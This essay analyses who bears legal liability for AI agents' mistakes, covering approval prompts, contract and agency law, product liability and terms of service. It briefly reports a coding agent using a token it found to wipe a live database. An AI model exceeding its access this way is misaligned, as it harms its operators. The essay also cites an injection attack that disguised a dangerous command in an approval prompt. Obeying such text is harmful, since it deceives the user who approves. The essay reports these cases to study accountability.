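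Edmond Awad, Sydney Levine and colleagues (2020) tested how the public divides blame in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about hypothetical cars that had killed a pedestrian. Each car had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could override the first, and either could be a human or a machine. In some versions, the primary driver was on a safe course until the secondary driver intervened and caused the death, so only the secondary driver had made a mistake. In others, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both had made mistakes.

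If only one driver made a mistake, participants blamed that driver more, whether it was a human or a machine. But if both made mistakes, participants blamed the machine less than the human. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not put enough pressure on manufacturers to make shared-control cars safe, and that national legislation might work better.

People reading a short story may judge differently from jurors who hear weeks of expert evidence. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* blamed the driver more than the company, which is consistent with the experiment, but the driver's conduct alone could explain that. The jury also punished Tesla heavily. The experiment is better evidence about first reactions, including those of police officers and journalists, than about how a trial ends.

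### How people use approval prompts

An approval prompt for an AI agent differs from a transition demand in two ways. First, an agent can usually wait hours for an answer, whereas a car cannot pause on a motorway while its user thinks. An agent's user is therefore seldom short of time and is more likely to lack information or attention. Second, a user who clicks "approve" does not take over the work; the agent still carries out the step, and may do it badly.

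By default, Anthropic's programming agent, Claude Code, asks the user for approval before it runs many commands or changes files. Anthropic reported in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users approve 93 per cent of these prompts.

Even a careful user can have a high approval rate. If 98 of 100 requests are harmless, a user who checks every one and rejects the two harmful ones will approve 98 per cent, while someone who clicks "approve" without reading will approve 100 per cent. To tell these users apart, a company would need to measure how often people approve harmful requests, not just how often they approve requests overall.

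Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how supervision changes with experience:

| | New users | Users with about 750 sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent proceeds with full automatic approval | About 20 per cent | Over 40 per cent |
| Turns in which the user interrupts the agent | 5 per cent | About 9 per cent |

Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but interrupted it more often. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something looks wrong. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as users interrupted it.

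This explanation is plausible, and it suggests that a user who turns off prompts may still be supervising. But the figures do not show whether users interrupted in time, or whether they caught the mistakes that mattered. People who reach 750 sessions may also have differed from other users from the start. Most importantly, Claude Code's users are largely programmers, who can often read the agent's work and restore an earlier version of a file. Someone who uses an agent to sell a car may be unable to do either.

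The same study covered nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. About 73 per cent appeared to have some human involvement, and only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. These are rough estimates, because Anthropic classified the actions with its own model and could not see everything its customers did. They still suggest that an agent could ask for approval much less often. If it asked only about irreversible actions, a user would see about eight prompts per thousand actions.

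Companies are already trying to ask users for approval less often. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic reported that confining Claude Code to a restricted part of the computer, where it can do little damage, had reduced prompts by 84 per cent in internal use. Its later auto mode uses another AI model to approve routine steps and block dangerous ones. That model missed 17 per cent of the cases in a test on 52 real instances of an agent going beyond what its user wanted. A user in auto mode would not have been asked about those actions, and switching on a general setting is much weaker evidence of consent to them than approving each one would have been.

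### The rare prompt and the fiftieth prompt

Suppose the agent that wrote the false used-car advertisement had worked for an hour without interruption and then asked the seller one question. It told the seller that the advertisement described the car as accident-free, that the seller had not provided this information, and that a buyer might rely on it, and it offered to remove the sentence. A seller who knew about a previous crash and still clicked "publish" would have made a real decision and should be held responsible for it.

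Now suppose the agent had already asked for permission to do 49 harmless things, such as opening a website, resizing a photograph and filling in a postcode. The fiftieth prompt is "Allow the agent to submit this form?", and the form contains the false sentence. The seller clicks "allow", as they did every other time. If checking each request properly took 30 seconds, checking all 50 would take 25 minutes, which the seller could have spent writing the advertisement themselves.

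Research on computer security supports the distinction. Bonnie Anderson and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, scanned people's brains while they looked at security warnings. Activity in visual areas fell sharply the second time a person saw the same warning and kept falling after that. Warnings that changed their appearance held people's attention better. A user may therefore see the fiftieth prompt less clearly than the first without having decided to ignore it.

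In *Alice in Warningland*, Devdatta Akhawe and Adrienne Porter Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million warnings shown to users of the Chrome and Firefox web browsers, and found that design can make a large difference to whether people heed them. Chrome users clicked through about 70 per cent of warnings about website security certificates, which are often false alarms, while Firefox users clicked through 33 per cent. Firefox users clicked through only about 7 per cent of warnings that a site contained malware. People do heed some warnings, so a company whose users approve nearly everything should not assume that the users are the problem.

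### What a click would need to return responsibility

The requirements in section 7 of the Act can be adapted to AI agents, although no law currently does this.

| Transition demand in a car | Approval prompt in an AI agent |
|---|---|
| Every lawful user can perceive it | An ordinary user can understand what the agent will do, to whom, at what cost, and whether it is reversible |
| The user has time to prepare and take control | The user has the relevant facts and can take as long as they need to check them |
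| The car drives safely in the meantime | The agent does nothing irreversible while it waits |
| A further alert marks the end of the period | The agent makes clear when an offer or deadline is about to expire |
| The car copes safely if nobody responds | Silence counts as a refusal, and the agent leaves matters in a safe state |

Unlike a car's alert, an approval prompt must also describe accurately what the system is about to do, because the user often has no other way to see it. A driver can look through the windscreen, but a person approving a payment may depend entirely on the agent's description of it. In 2025, researchers at the security company Checkmarx showed that an attacker could plant text that, when Claude Code read it, made its approval request look harmless and hid a dangerous command. A user deceived in this way has not meaningfully agreed to the command.

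Prompts must also be infrequent enough for people to read them. A legal maximum would be hard to set, since a nervous user might want to approve everything, so it would be better to test whether the prompts work. The company could occasionally insert a request that is plainly wrong, block it from having any effect, and record how many users reject it. A click is good evidence of a decision if 95 per cent reject the request, but if only 30 per cent do, the company knows that most of its users are not really checking and should not be able to treat their clicks as decisions. As with takeover times, it should pay particular attention to the users who do worst.

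Approving a prompt should return responsibility to the user only for what the prompt described. A user who approves the purchase of a £200 flight to Rome has accepted the destination and the price. If the agent then enters the wrong passenger's name, that is an error in execution, and the approval should not cover it. To make the user responsible for the name, the company would have to display it in the prompt.

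### Users who ignore clear warnings

There are good reasons to hold users responsible for what they approve. An adult who reads an accurate warning and proceeds anyway has made a choice, and the company may have no right to overrule it. Often only the user knows the relevant fact, such as whether the car has been in an accident. If approval never had legal consequences, users would have less reason to read prompts, and careful customers might pay higher prices to cover the losses of careless ones.

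The argument for holding users responsible after a warning is convincing when the warning is rare, specific and easy to act on. It is much weaker for the fiftieth routine prompt, because the company chose how many prompts to show and could measure their effect. If routine prompts shifted responsibility just as easily, a company could add them simply to move liability to its users.

Many cases will fall between these extremes, and the answer can then differ for each of the three kinds of responsibility. A prosecutor should have to show what the user knew, because a hurried click is poor evidence of an intention to deceive a buyer. If the user and the company dispute compensation, a court could divide the loss, so a user who skimmed a reasonably clear prompt might bear 30 per cent of it. A regulator could still penalise the company for prompts that most people fail to understand, even if that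 user understood them.

The buyer of the car never saw the prompt. Whether the seller clicked "allow" after careful thought or by habit may affect how the seller and the company split the cost, but it doesn't justify either of them paying the buyer less.

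## Who answers for an AI agent under present law

Contract law generally treats an AI agent's actions as those of the person using it, who has no equivalent of the immunity that Britain plans to give a user-in-charge. Whether that person must also pay for the agent's mistakes, and whether a company shares the cost, depends on several bodies of law, most of which predate AI agents.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada: blaming the chatbot

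After a grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that Moffatt could buy a ticket at the normal price and claim the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's real policy did not allow claims after travel, and the airline refused to pay.

Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. In February 2024 the tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation, a careless false statement on which someone reasonably relies. According to the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz, the tribunal rejected the argument that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and held that a company is responsible for everything on its website, whether it comes from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada pointed out that another page gave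 the correct policy, but the tribunal saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

The award was about C$812, including interest and fees, and the decision does not bind other courts. Air Canada said it would comply. A German court used similar reasoning in June 2026 when it held Google liable for its AI search summaries. *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) reports that the court rejected the defence that users can check the summaries for themselves.

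Air Canada's argument failed because software is not a legal person. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper on English law, explains that this can create "liability gaps", where an AI system causes harm but no person or company is liable. The Commission does not assume that every gap needs filling. Nobody is liable for many harms that people already suffer, such as losses from accidents that reasonable care would not have prevented.

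### Contracts made by an agent

The Law Commission imagines a user who tells an AI agent to plan and book a holiday. The agent negotiates a room and a price with a hotel's AI agent, and neither the user nor anyone at the hotel reviews the deal before it is made.

The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model statute adopted by every state except New York, addressed contracts made by software long before AI agents existed. Under section 14, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. If a user's agent books a hotel room this way, the contract is between the user and the hotel. The statute's official commentary treats the software as a tool and whoever uses it as responsible for the results.

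The E-SIGN Act, a federal law of 2000, prevents courts from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, but only if the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". The law firm Baker McKenzie points out that this condition leaves courts some room to decide when attribution is appropriate.

UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for trade law, has published a more detailed set of rules called the Model Law on Automated Contracting. UNCITRAL adopted it in July 2024, but it has no force in a country until that country enacts it. Article 7 works as follows:

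1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies.
2. Otherwise, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose.
3. That person cannot escape attribution solely because the outcome was unexpected.

It may not be obvious who "used" the system. UNCITRAL's guide to the model law identifies the user as the person with the strongest link to the action, and suggests considering who put the system to work, who controlled its settings and who benefited. That person need not have known about each step. In the holiday example, these factors point to the traveller, although the company that runs the agent controls many of its settings.

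Article 7 of the model law attributes an action to a person but leaves the legal consequences, including liability, to other law. It also does not affect any claim the user has against the company that supplied the system. A traveller might therefore have to pay the hotel for a room they never wanted and then try to recover the money from the supplier.

### When the agent makes a mistake

Under section 10 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, someone who types 11 instead of 1 on a shop's automated website can cancel the order if the site gave them no chance to prevent or correct the error. They must report the error promptly, follow reasonable instructions for returning the goods, and not have benefited from them. But the rule covers errors that an individual makes when dealing with somebody else's software. It was not written for a person whose own agent orders 11 of something, and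 a court might well refuse to extend it to that case.

Such a user would have to rely on the general law of mistake, which usually depends on what the parties knew. That test is hard to apply when neither was paying attention. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), Singapore's highest court considered cryptocurrency trades that two computer programs had made at about 250 times the market price, after a system failure at Quoine, which ran the exchange. Quoine reversed the trades and argued that B2C2 must have known the price was a mistake. The majority looked at what B2C2's programmer knew when writing the program, as Solicitors Journal explains, and Quoine lost.

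The programs in *Quoine* were deterministic (the same input always produced the same output), so it made some sense to look for the intention behind a trade in the programmer's mind. That is harder when a language model books a hotel, because its developer had no particular booking in mind and the user may have typed only one sentence.

Under Article 8 of UNCITRAL's model law, which countries can choose to leave out, the other party to a deal cannot rely on an AI agent's action if the agent's user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. Suppose an agent is selling a car worth £12,000. If it offers the car for £120, any sensible buyer should realise that the price is a mistake, so the seller can probably refuse. If it offers the car for £11,000, the buyer has no reason to suspect an error and can hold the seller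 to the price.

This rule protects users from absurd errors but not from plausible ones, which are probably more common and harder to notice. The requirement that the user could not reasonably have expected the action may also become harder to meet, because companies warn their customers that agents make mistakes. A buyer could argue that a user who had read this warning should have expected a mistake.

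Consumer law helps with some ordinary purchases. In Britain, a person who buys goods online from a business can usually cancel within 14 days of delivery without giving a reason, whether they or their agent chose the wrong item. This right does not cover flights or hotel rooms booked for particular dates. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) notes that the European Law Institute adopted model rules in 2025 for contracts that consumers make through digital assistants. These rules are not legally binding.

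### Limits on the agent's authority

A user might also object that the agent had no permission to make the deal. The law of agency, which governs people who act for others, has long dealt with similar objections about human representatives. It calls the person who delegates the work the principal.

An agent has *actual authority* to do what the principal has told it to do, or has allowed by implication. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz suggest that a user's commands and permission settings could be evidence that an AI agent had express authority. Authority might be implied if the user has repeatedly let the agent do something. For example, a user who has let an agent reorder printer ink every month for a year would struggle to deny that it had authority to place the next order.

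An agent has *apparent authority* if the principal's own words or conduct lead another person to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. Suppose a furniture shop privately tells its customer-service agent never to refund more than £50, but says on its website that the agent can settle any complaint. If the agent promises a customer a £200 refund, the customer could hold the shop to that promise, because the customer had no way to know about the limit.

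A principal can also approve an unauthorised act afterwards, which lawyers call *ratification*. A user who learns that the agent has booked a more expensive hotel than they allowed, and stays there anyway, will probably have to pay.

Apparent authority is harder to apply to consumers. A shop that receives an order from a customer's agent sees a valid login and a working card, but not the instruction "spend no more than £100". Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz consider it unsettled when a consumer's use of an agent should entitle a shop to assume the agent has authority. It's also unclear whether a person has accepted a website's terms if only their agent read them.

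A user's permission may not be enough to make an AI agent's access to a website lawful. Amazon sued Perplexity, the AI company that made the shopping agent Comet, rather than the customers who had asked Comet to log in to their Amazon accounts. In March 2026 a federal court in California ordered Perplexity to stop, ruling that Comet had probably broken computer-access law because Amazon had not authorised it. Baker McKenzie reports that the order is on hold during an appeal.

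### Mobley v. Workday: the supplier as agent

Agency law has also allowed a claim against a company that supplies AI to deployers. Workday sells software that screens job applicants for employers. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, alleges that employers using Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs and that the software discriminated against him.

Workday argued that it was not Mobley's prospective employer. In July 2024 the federal court for the Northern District of California let most of the discrimination claims proceed anyway, because American employment law can also cover an employer's agents. Employers had allegedly let Workday decide which applicants to reject, which is traditionally part of the employer's job.

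The alleged agent in the case was Workday, a company that can be sued and can pay, although news reports sometimes describe the case as treating AI as an agent. The decision therefore does not solve the problem that software lacks legal personality. It shows that a supplier can be directly liable if its product takes over a decision that the law regulates, even though another business chose to use the product.

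In May 2025 the court allowed the age-discrimination claim to go forward on behalf of other applicants aged 40 or over. Both rulings concern whether and how the claims can proceed. As of December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether Workday's software discriminated.

### Does agency law fit software?

An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of American law, both sides must agree to the relationship, and software cannot agree to anything. The *Restatement* classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A court that applied the rules on authority to an AI agent would therefore be doing so by analogy.

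Kolt finds the analogy useful for identifying problems. A principal often knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing, cannot specify every detail in advance, and needs the agent to be loyal. These problems also arise with AI agents. Kolt is more doubtful that the usual remedies employers rely on, such as bonuses, supervision and the threat of dismissal, will work on them. An AI system cannot spend a bonus, may act too fast for anyone to watch, and may make decisions that nobody can interpret.

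Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue that applying agency law directly to software is not the best way to understand or manage it. They would instead use the law to list harms for engineers to prevent. One of their tools is the application programming interface, or API, the fixed set of requests that one computer system accepts from another. A restaurant could set its system to reject any order for more than 50 pizzas, which would address some legal scholars' fear that an agent might order a thousand by mistake. They also want developers to train agents to follow a duty of loyalty, which they consider missing from current computer science.

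Engineering of this kind can stop an order for a thousand pizzas more reliably than a lawsuit can. It is less useful if the agent orders one pizza with an ingredient the user is allergic to, since the restaurant's system has no basis for rejecting that order. Technical limits do not determine who bears the cost of errors that look normal.

A principal who carelessly chooses, trains or supervises an agent is liable for the resulting harm. This part of agency law applies to AI agents without much difficulty because it concerns the principal's own conduct. In an ordinary negligence claim, a court can ask whether a business ignored complaints or failed to test the agent before letting it speak to customers. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz expects the standard of care to rise as good practice becomes established, so a level of supervision that seems reasonable today might later count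 as negligent.

Private users are less able to do any of this. They cannot test an agent on a thousand sample purchases, so a court would presumably expect only basic precautions from them, such as setting a sensible spending limit and stopping the agent once it has clearly gone wrong.

### Negligence by users, deployers and developers

*Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* (July 2026) is the most detailed account of how English law applies to AI. Lavy, Munden and colleagues wrote it for the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos. It covers unintended harm and does not bind courts, though they have often cited the taskforce's earlier work on digital assets.

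The taskforce concluded that a developer, a deployer or both are "highly likely" to be liable for harm an AI system causes when acting autonomously, unless its actions were unforeseeable. *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*, Pinsent Masons' account of the taskforce's statement, adds that much depends on the system's abilities and on how closely someone supervised it, or should have.

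A company that trains a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for unforeseeable or insufficiently tested uses of it, according to *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*, a summary by Whittaker, a lawyer who advised on the statement. Someone who builds an application for a narrow purpose is more likely to be liable, and so is a careless user. A small firm that turns a general model into a tax-filing agent could therefore be easier to sue than the much larger company whose model it licenses.

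Nobody can be vicariously liable for the AI system itself, but an employer can be vicariously liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly at work. If the employee used it with proper care, the claimant needs another legal basis for the claim.

Foreseeability is central to these questions but difficult to apply, as an example from the Law Commission shows. A household robot has passed an enormous number of safety tests but injures a baby while cleaning, for reasons nobody can discover. The law does not require anyone to foresee exactly how harm comes about, and a robot moving around a baby could obviously hurt it, so the manufacturer would struggle to argue that the injury was unforeseeable. Its better defence is that it took every reasonable precaution and so was not negligent. If a court agrees, the family may get nothing in negligence, even though the robot caused the injury.

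A negligence claim is even harder to win when the loss is purely financial. English law rarely compensates people for negligence that loses them money, as opposed to causing injury or property damage, unless the defendant took on some responsibility towards them. American courts often apply a similar limit. Most mistakes an office or shopping agent can make, such as a bad purchase or a wrong price, cost people only money, so a stranger who loses money this way will usually find it hard to sue a developer they have never dealt with.

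The buyer of the misdescribed used car has a better claim against the seller. Under the Misrepresentation Act 1967, someone whose false statement persuades another person to sign a contract must generally pay damages, unless they can prove they had reasonable grounds to believe it. The taskforce thinks a person who presents a chatbot as speaking for them will generally be liable for its careless false statements. A seller who let an agent write the advertisement and publish it before the seller had read it would have trouble proving they had reasonable grounds to believe anything in it.

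### California's AB 316

Under California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. This applies to users as well as companies, so if the buyer sued, a Californian car seller could not argue that the false sentence was the agent's own doing.

Under AB 316, the injured person still has to prove negligence, a defective product or some other ground for a claim. Defendants keep their other arguments, such as causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of other people. In a claim over a disastrous purchase, an operator could argue that the user ignored three clear warnings, and a jury could divide the blame between them, as the Florida jury did with Tesla and the driver.

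AB 316 forbids the defence that "the AI did it by itself" but apparently allows the defence that "nobody could have foreseen that the AI would do this", and the same evidence could support both. The law's main effect is probably to stop companies from treating autonomy as a complete defence. Courts will have to decide how much of the autonomy argument companies can still make through the permitted defences.

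### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive treats software and AI systems as products, so the manufacturer of a defective agent is strictly liable for the harm it causes. Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An agent released earlier stays under the old rules, but a later update that substantially changes it can bring it under the new ones.

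A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, how the manufacturer presented the product, how people could be expected to use it, and the effect of its ability to keep learning after release. The test concerns safety rather than general quality, so an agent is not defective merely because its emails are poorly written.

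The directive also allows only individuals to claim, and only for death or injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. It excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes and data used for professional purposes. If each of these errors results from a defect, the outcomes would be as follows.

| What the agent does | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
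|---|---|
| Orders the wrong medicine, which makes the user ill | Yes, for the injury |
| Deletes a family's photographs | Yes, unless they can restore the files at no cost |
| Deletes a company's customer database | No |
| Books a flight for the wrong month | No, because the loss is only financial |
| Sends a private medical letter to the wrong person | Not for the breach of privacy itself, though data protection law may help |

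Proving a defect in an AI system could be very hard, so the directive helps claimants. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and must presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume the defect, its link to the harm or both, as long as the claimant shows these are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption. It cannot use a contract to exclude its liability to the injured person, but a court can reduce the award if that person was also at fault.

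In English law, the strict product liability regime in the Consumer Protection Act 1987 probably does not cover software unless it is built into a physical object, according to the taskforce. It covers a household robot but probably not an agent that exists only in the cloud. The Law Commission's *Product liability* consultation, open until 14 January 2027, provisionally proposes extending the regime to software and AI and compensating people for lost data. The Commission expects to make final recommendations in late 2027. Northern Ireland, by contrast, is due to adopt the EU's rules by 9 December 2026, according to the law firm CMS's *Product Liability reform*, so the United Kingdom will have two systems.

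### Terms of service

Responsibility between the user and the company that runs the agent depends first on their contract, which the company writes. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for American consumers required users to check the accuracy of its services' output and limited OpenAI's total liability to the greater of $100 or what the user had paid in the previous 12 months. A user who paid $20 a month could therefore recover at most $240, even if an agent had wasted $3,000 on the wrong flights.

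Anthropic's consumer terms of 2025 dealt with agents more directly, making users responsible for all "actions" the service took on their instructions and telling them not to rely on those actions without checking them independently. The terms limited Anthropic's liability to $100 or six months' payments. They left the user to bear the loss from most mistaken purchases and messages, whether the error was in the instruction or in how the service carried it out.

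Courts may not enforce every such term. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, a business that supplies a service to a consumer must use reasonable care and skill, and digital content must be of satisfactory quality and match its description. The business cannot contract out of these duties. Other terms do not bind the consumer if they are unfair, which broadly means that they create a significant imbalance against the consumer, contrary to good faith. A term that makes the user pay for every error in execution, even those the user could not have detected, looks open to challenge as unfair. EU law has a similar test.

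American consumers have less protection. A court can refuse to enforce an unconscionable term, meaning one that is extremely one-sided and usually imposed without real choice, but unconscionability is hard to prove. California law also prevents companies from using a contract to escape responsibility for their own fraud or deliberate harm. It is not clear that either rule would invalidate a $240 limit on liability for an honest mistake.

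Businesses have more room to negotiate. A deployer can ask its supplier to cover losses from an agent's unauthorised actions, while a supplier may insist that the deployer keep a human in the loop. Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz point out that these arrangements do not bind consumers or regulators. Air Canada would still have owed Moffatt the money even if a supplier had agreed to cover losses caused by its chatbot.

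### Criminal offences and regulatory duties

Unlike speeding, fraud and many other serious offences that an AI agent might seem to commit require a guilty state of mind.

The Law Commission gives the example of a company that lets an AI system handle all its messages to investors. The system learns that false statements attract more money and starts making them, and no employee reads the messages. It is an offence to make such statements knowingly or recklessly. The company did not know about them, and it was reckless only if it was aware of the risk and unreasonably took it. Unless the prosecution can prove recklessness, nobody is guilty, even though investors have been deceived.

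The private seller of the used car would probably escape a fraud conviction for the same reason, but a dealership might still be convicted of misleading consumers. In Britain, a trader can commit this offence without knowing that its information about a product is false, but has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions and exercised due diligence. The dealership would have to explain how it had checked the agent's work.

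Developers and deployers may also have duties to regulators. The EU's AI Act, for example, sets separate obligations for the "providers" that develop AI systems and the "deployers" that use them.

### What each party bears

| Party | To the other side of a deal | To other people who are harmed | Criminal and regulatory responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | Bound by what the agent agrees, with narrow exceptions for mistakes and lack of authority | Liable for their own carelessness | Mainly if they knew of the wrong or recklessly risked it |
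| Deployer | Bound in the same way, and responsible for what the agent tells customers | Liable for poor selection, testing or supervision | Consumer, discrimination and sector rules, some of which require no guilty knowledge |
| Developer or platform operator | Usually not a party; owes the user whatever its terms and consumer law require | Liable for negligence, and in the EU for injury, property damage and lost personal data caused by a defect | Its own duties under laws such as the AI Act |

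The deployer is the most exposed of the three, because it has customers who can sue it and regulators who already supervise it. The private user faces fewer kinds of claim but is the least able to pass a loss on. If the false sentence about accidents made the buyer pay £2,000 too much, the buyer can probably recover that sum from the seller. The seller can then try to recover it from the operator, but few people would go to court for £2,000 when they would have to overcome the operator's limit on liability and show that it failed to use reasonable care.

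## The argument for moving responsibility to the system, and its hard cases

Present law leaves the user of an AI agent to bear most of the cost of its mistakes. The case for changing this borrows from the law on self-driving cars and has four premises:

1. People should answer for conduct that they control or can reasonably supervise.
2. If a company tells users that an agent needs no step-by-step supervision, those users do not control how it carries out a task.
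3. The company chose the agent's design and can correct it.
4. Users can reasonably rely on an agent that works within a stated operating domain and has met a proven standard.

The conclusion is that, while these conditions hold, responsibility for execution should move from the user to the company, but the user should remain responsible for the instruction. "The company" here means the developer or the platform operator, whichever should be held responsible.

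The first premise explains why it would be unfair to blame the user, but the third is needed to explain why the company should pay. Without the fourth, a user could escape responsibility by giving a delicate job to an untested agent. The second and fourth premises may be false of a particular agent, so someone could accept the argument and still deny that it applies to any agent now on sale.

Moving responsibility means something different for each kind of liability, so the argument might succeed for one and fail for another. In criminal law, a court could not convict the user for how the agent acted. In claims for compensation, the company would ultimately bear the loss, even if a hotel or a buyer could still claim from the user first. In regulation, a regulator could penalise the company for errors in execution.

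### Proposals to apply the British Act to AI agents

In a 2024 workshop paper, Smakman, Soder and colleagues used Britain's rules to propose an "autonomy scale" for AI agents. *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a later policy brief from the European think tank Interface, sets out five levels. At levels 1 and 2, the agent performs narrow tasks under close oversight, and the user remains largely liable. Responsibility starts to move towards developers at levels 3 and 4. At level 5, where the agent acts with minimal human involvement, developers bear more of it. Approval prompts and override features can return responsibility to a user who is able to intervene.

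The brief gets parts of British law wrong. The responsible company faces regulatory sanctions, whereas the brief presents manufacturers as directly liable for driving offences. The 2018 insurance statute also leaves the user's own liability unchanged, so it does not protect users from civil claims as the brief assumes.

A more important difference for AI agents is that under British law the driver's immunity begins only when an authorised feature is engaged, rather than growing by degrees with the car's autonomy. The driver of a very capable but unauthorised car remains liable. If legislators copied this rule exactly, it would not currently relieve any user of an AI agent of responsibility, because no authority authorises agents.

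In *A Model of Proactive Regulation for Autonomous Digital Systems* (2025), the legal researcher Helen Stamp also argues for extending the British model to other autonomous systems, including weapons. Stamp emphasizes approval before use. A company that cannot sell its product without approval has a strong reason to comply, and settling everyone's duties in advance gives powerful companies less chance to influence a regulator after an accident. No legislature appears to have adopted either proposal for AI agents.

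### Premise 1: control and supervision

The Law Commissions relied on this premise when they argued that the state cannot fairly prosecute people for not watching the road after telling them they don't have to. *Mind the Gaps* (2025), a paper on expressing traffic rules as computer code, applies the same premise to cars with no steering wheel or pedals. The person inside cannot intervene, so they cannot be responsible for the driving.

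If liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much control someone exercises, the rule might reward people for giving up control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) reports that Kolt raises this problem. An operator could avoid liability by failing to control its agent, and a user could do so by never looking at what the agent has done.

The words "can reasonably supervise" answer most of this objection, because they refer to what a person could have done without undue effort. A seller can read a 100-word advertisement in half a minute, so failing to read it is no excuse, but nobody could reasonably review the 4,000 web pages that an agent read to compare hotels. Kolt's own proposal would similarly divide liability among those who design, deploy and use agents, according to their ability to prevent harm and their resources to remedy it.

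Another objection is that people often have to pay for harm they did not control, as employers and German vehicle keepers do. But those rules exist to compensate victims, and liability under them does not imply that the employer or keeper did wrong. Premise 1 is therefore strongest as an argument against punishing the user. It does not show that an injured stranger should lose a claim against the user, unless someone else will pay at least as reliably.

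### Premise 2: wording and permissions

When a chatbot gives a single answer, the user controls what happens next because they can ignore it. *Acting with AI* (2026) contrasts this with agents, which go straight on to the next step and may have sent an email before the user sees anything.

A critic could reply that a user's wording affects almost everything an agent does, whereas a taxi passenger who says "the station, please" tells the driver nothing about how to drive. "Sell my car today" may produce a very different advertisement from "sell my car for as much as you can get".

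However, a user can influence what an agent does without controlling it, because people control an outcome through words only if they can tell roughly what difference the words will make. Gabison and Xian (2025) point out in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* that an agent may behave differently when a user rephrases a request without changing its meaning, or even repeats it exactly. If "a good hotel" produces a £150 room and "a nice hotel" produces a £900 one, the user has affected the result without being able to choose it.

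The critic is right about clear wording. "Do whatever it takes" is part of the instruction, and the user should answer for what a competent human assistant would understand by it. But no user can cover every situation in advance, and Gabison and Xian say that doing so would be impossibly costly. The agent has to fill the gaps, and a fair rule would compare its choices with those of a competent assistant.

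Users also choose an agent's permissions, which gives them a kind of control that car passengers lack. Someone who hands over a bank card and full access to their email has decided how much damage the agent can do. But giving an agent access is not the same as asking it to misuse that access, just as an employer who gives a cleaner the office keys has not asked the cleaner to read the files.

The user and the developer can share responsibility when the user grants permissions carelessly. *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026) describes a sales team that lets an agent edit its customer database and asks it to merge duplicate records. The agent merges two records that are not duplicates, and a customer's history disappears. Hennis holds the developer responsible for any fault in how the agent merges records, and the team responsible for allowing edits without review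 and for giving an untested instruction.

An agent can also obtain access that nobody meant to give it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an incident in April 2026 at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. A coding agent working in a test environment had a problem with its login details. It found a token for PocketOS's cloud account in an unrelated file and used it to wipe the storage volume that held the live database. PocketOS had left a powerful token within the agent's reach, which was risky, but it had not chosen the deletion.

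*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives a simpler test from a 1978 Indian case about an employee's fraud. The test is whether the agent acted within the scope someone had configured for it. This works well if an agent exceeds a £200 spending limit. But in other cases it would leave the user responsible for far too much, because most errors, such as booking the wrong month, are within the agent's permissions.

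A company could also try to defeat premise 2 by adding a single sentence to its terms that tells users to check everything. That sentence should count only if ordinary users can realistically do the checking. It should count for even less if the company advertises that the agent will work while its user sleeps.

### Premise 3: design and correction

Gabison and Xian connect this premise to an economic theory that places liability on whoever can avoid an accident at the lowest cost. Users may not be able to tell whether an agent has a defect, and even those who can may not be able to change how it works. The company can correct the same error for everyone at once.

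They also explain why companies might resist. A company cannot foresee every use of a general-purpose agent, so it may face risks it cannot estimate. They suggest that legislators and courts first clarify who is liable, so that companies and users can then divide the risk by contract. A company could also make its risks more predictable by promising less. For example, it might accept responsibility for booking refundable hotels but not for trading shares, much as a carmaker can sell a self-driving feature that works only on motorways.

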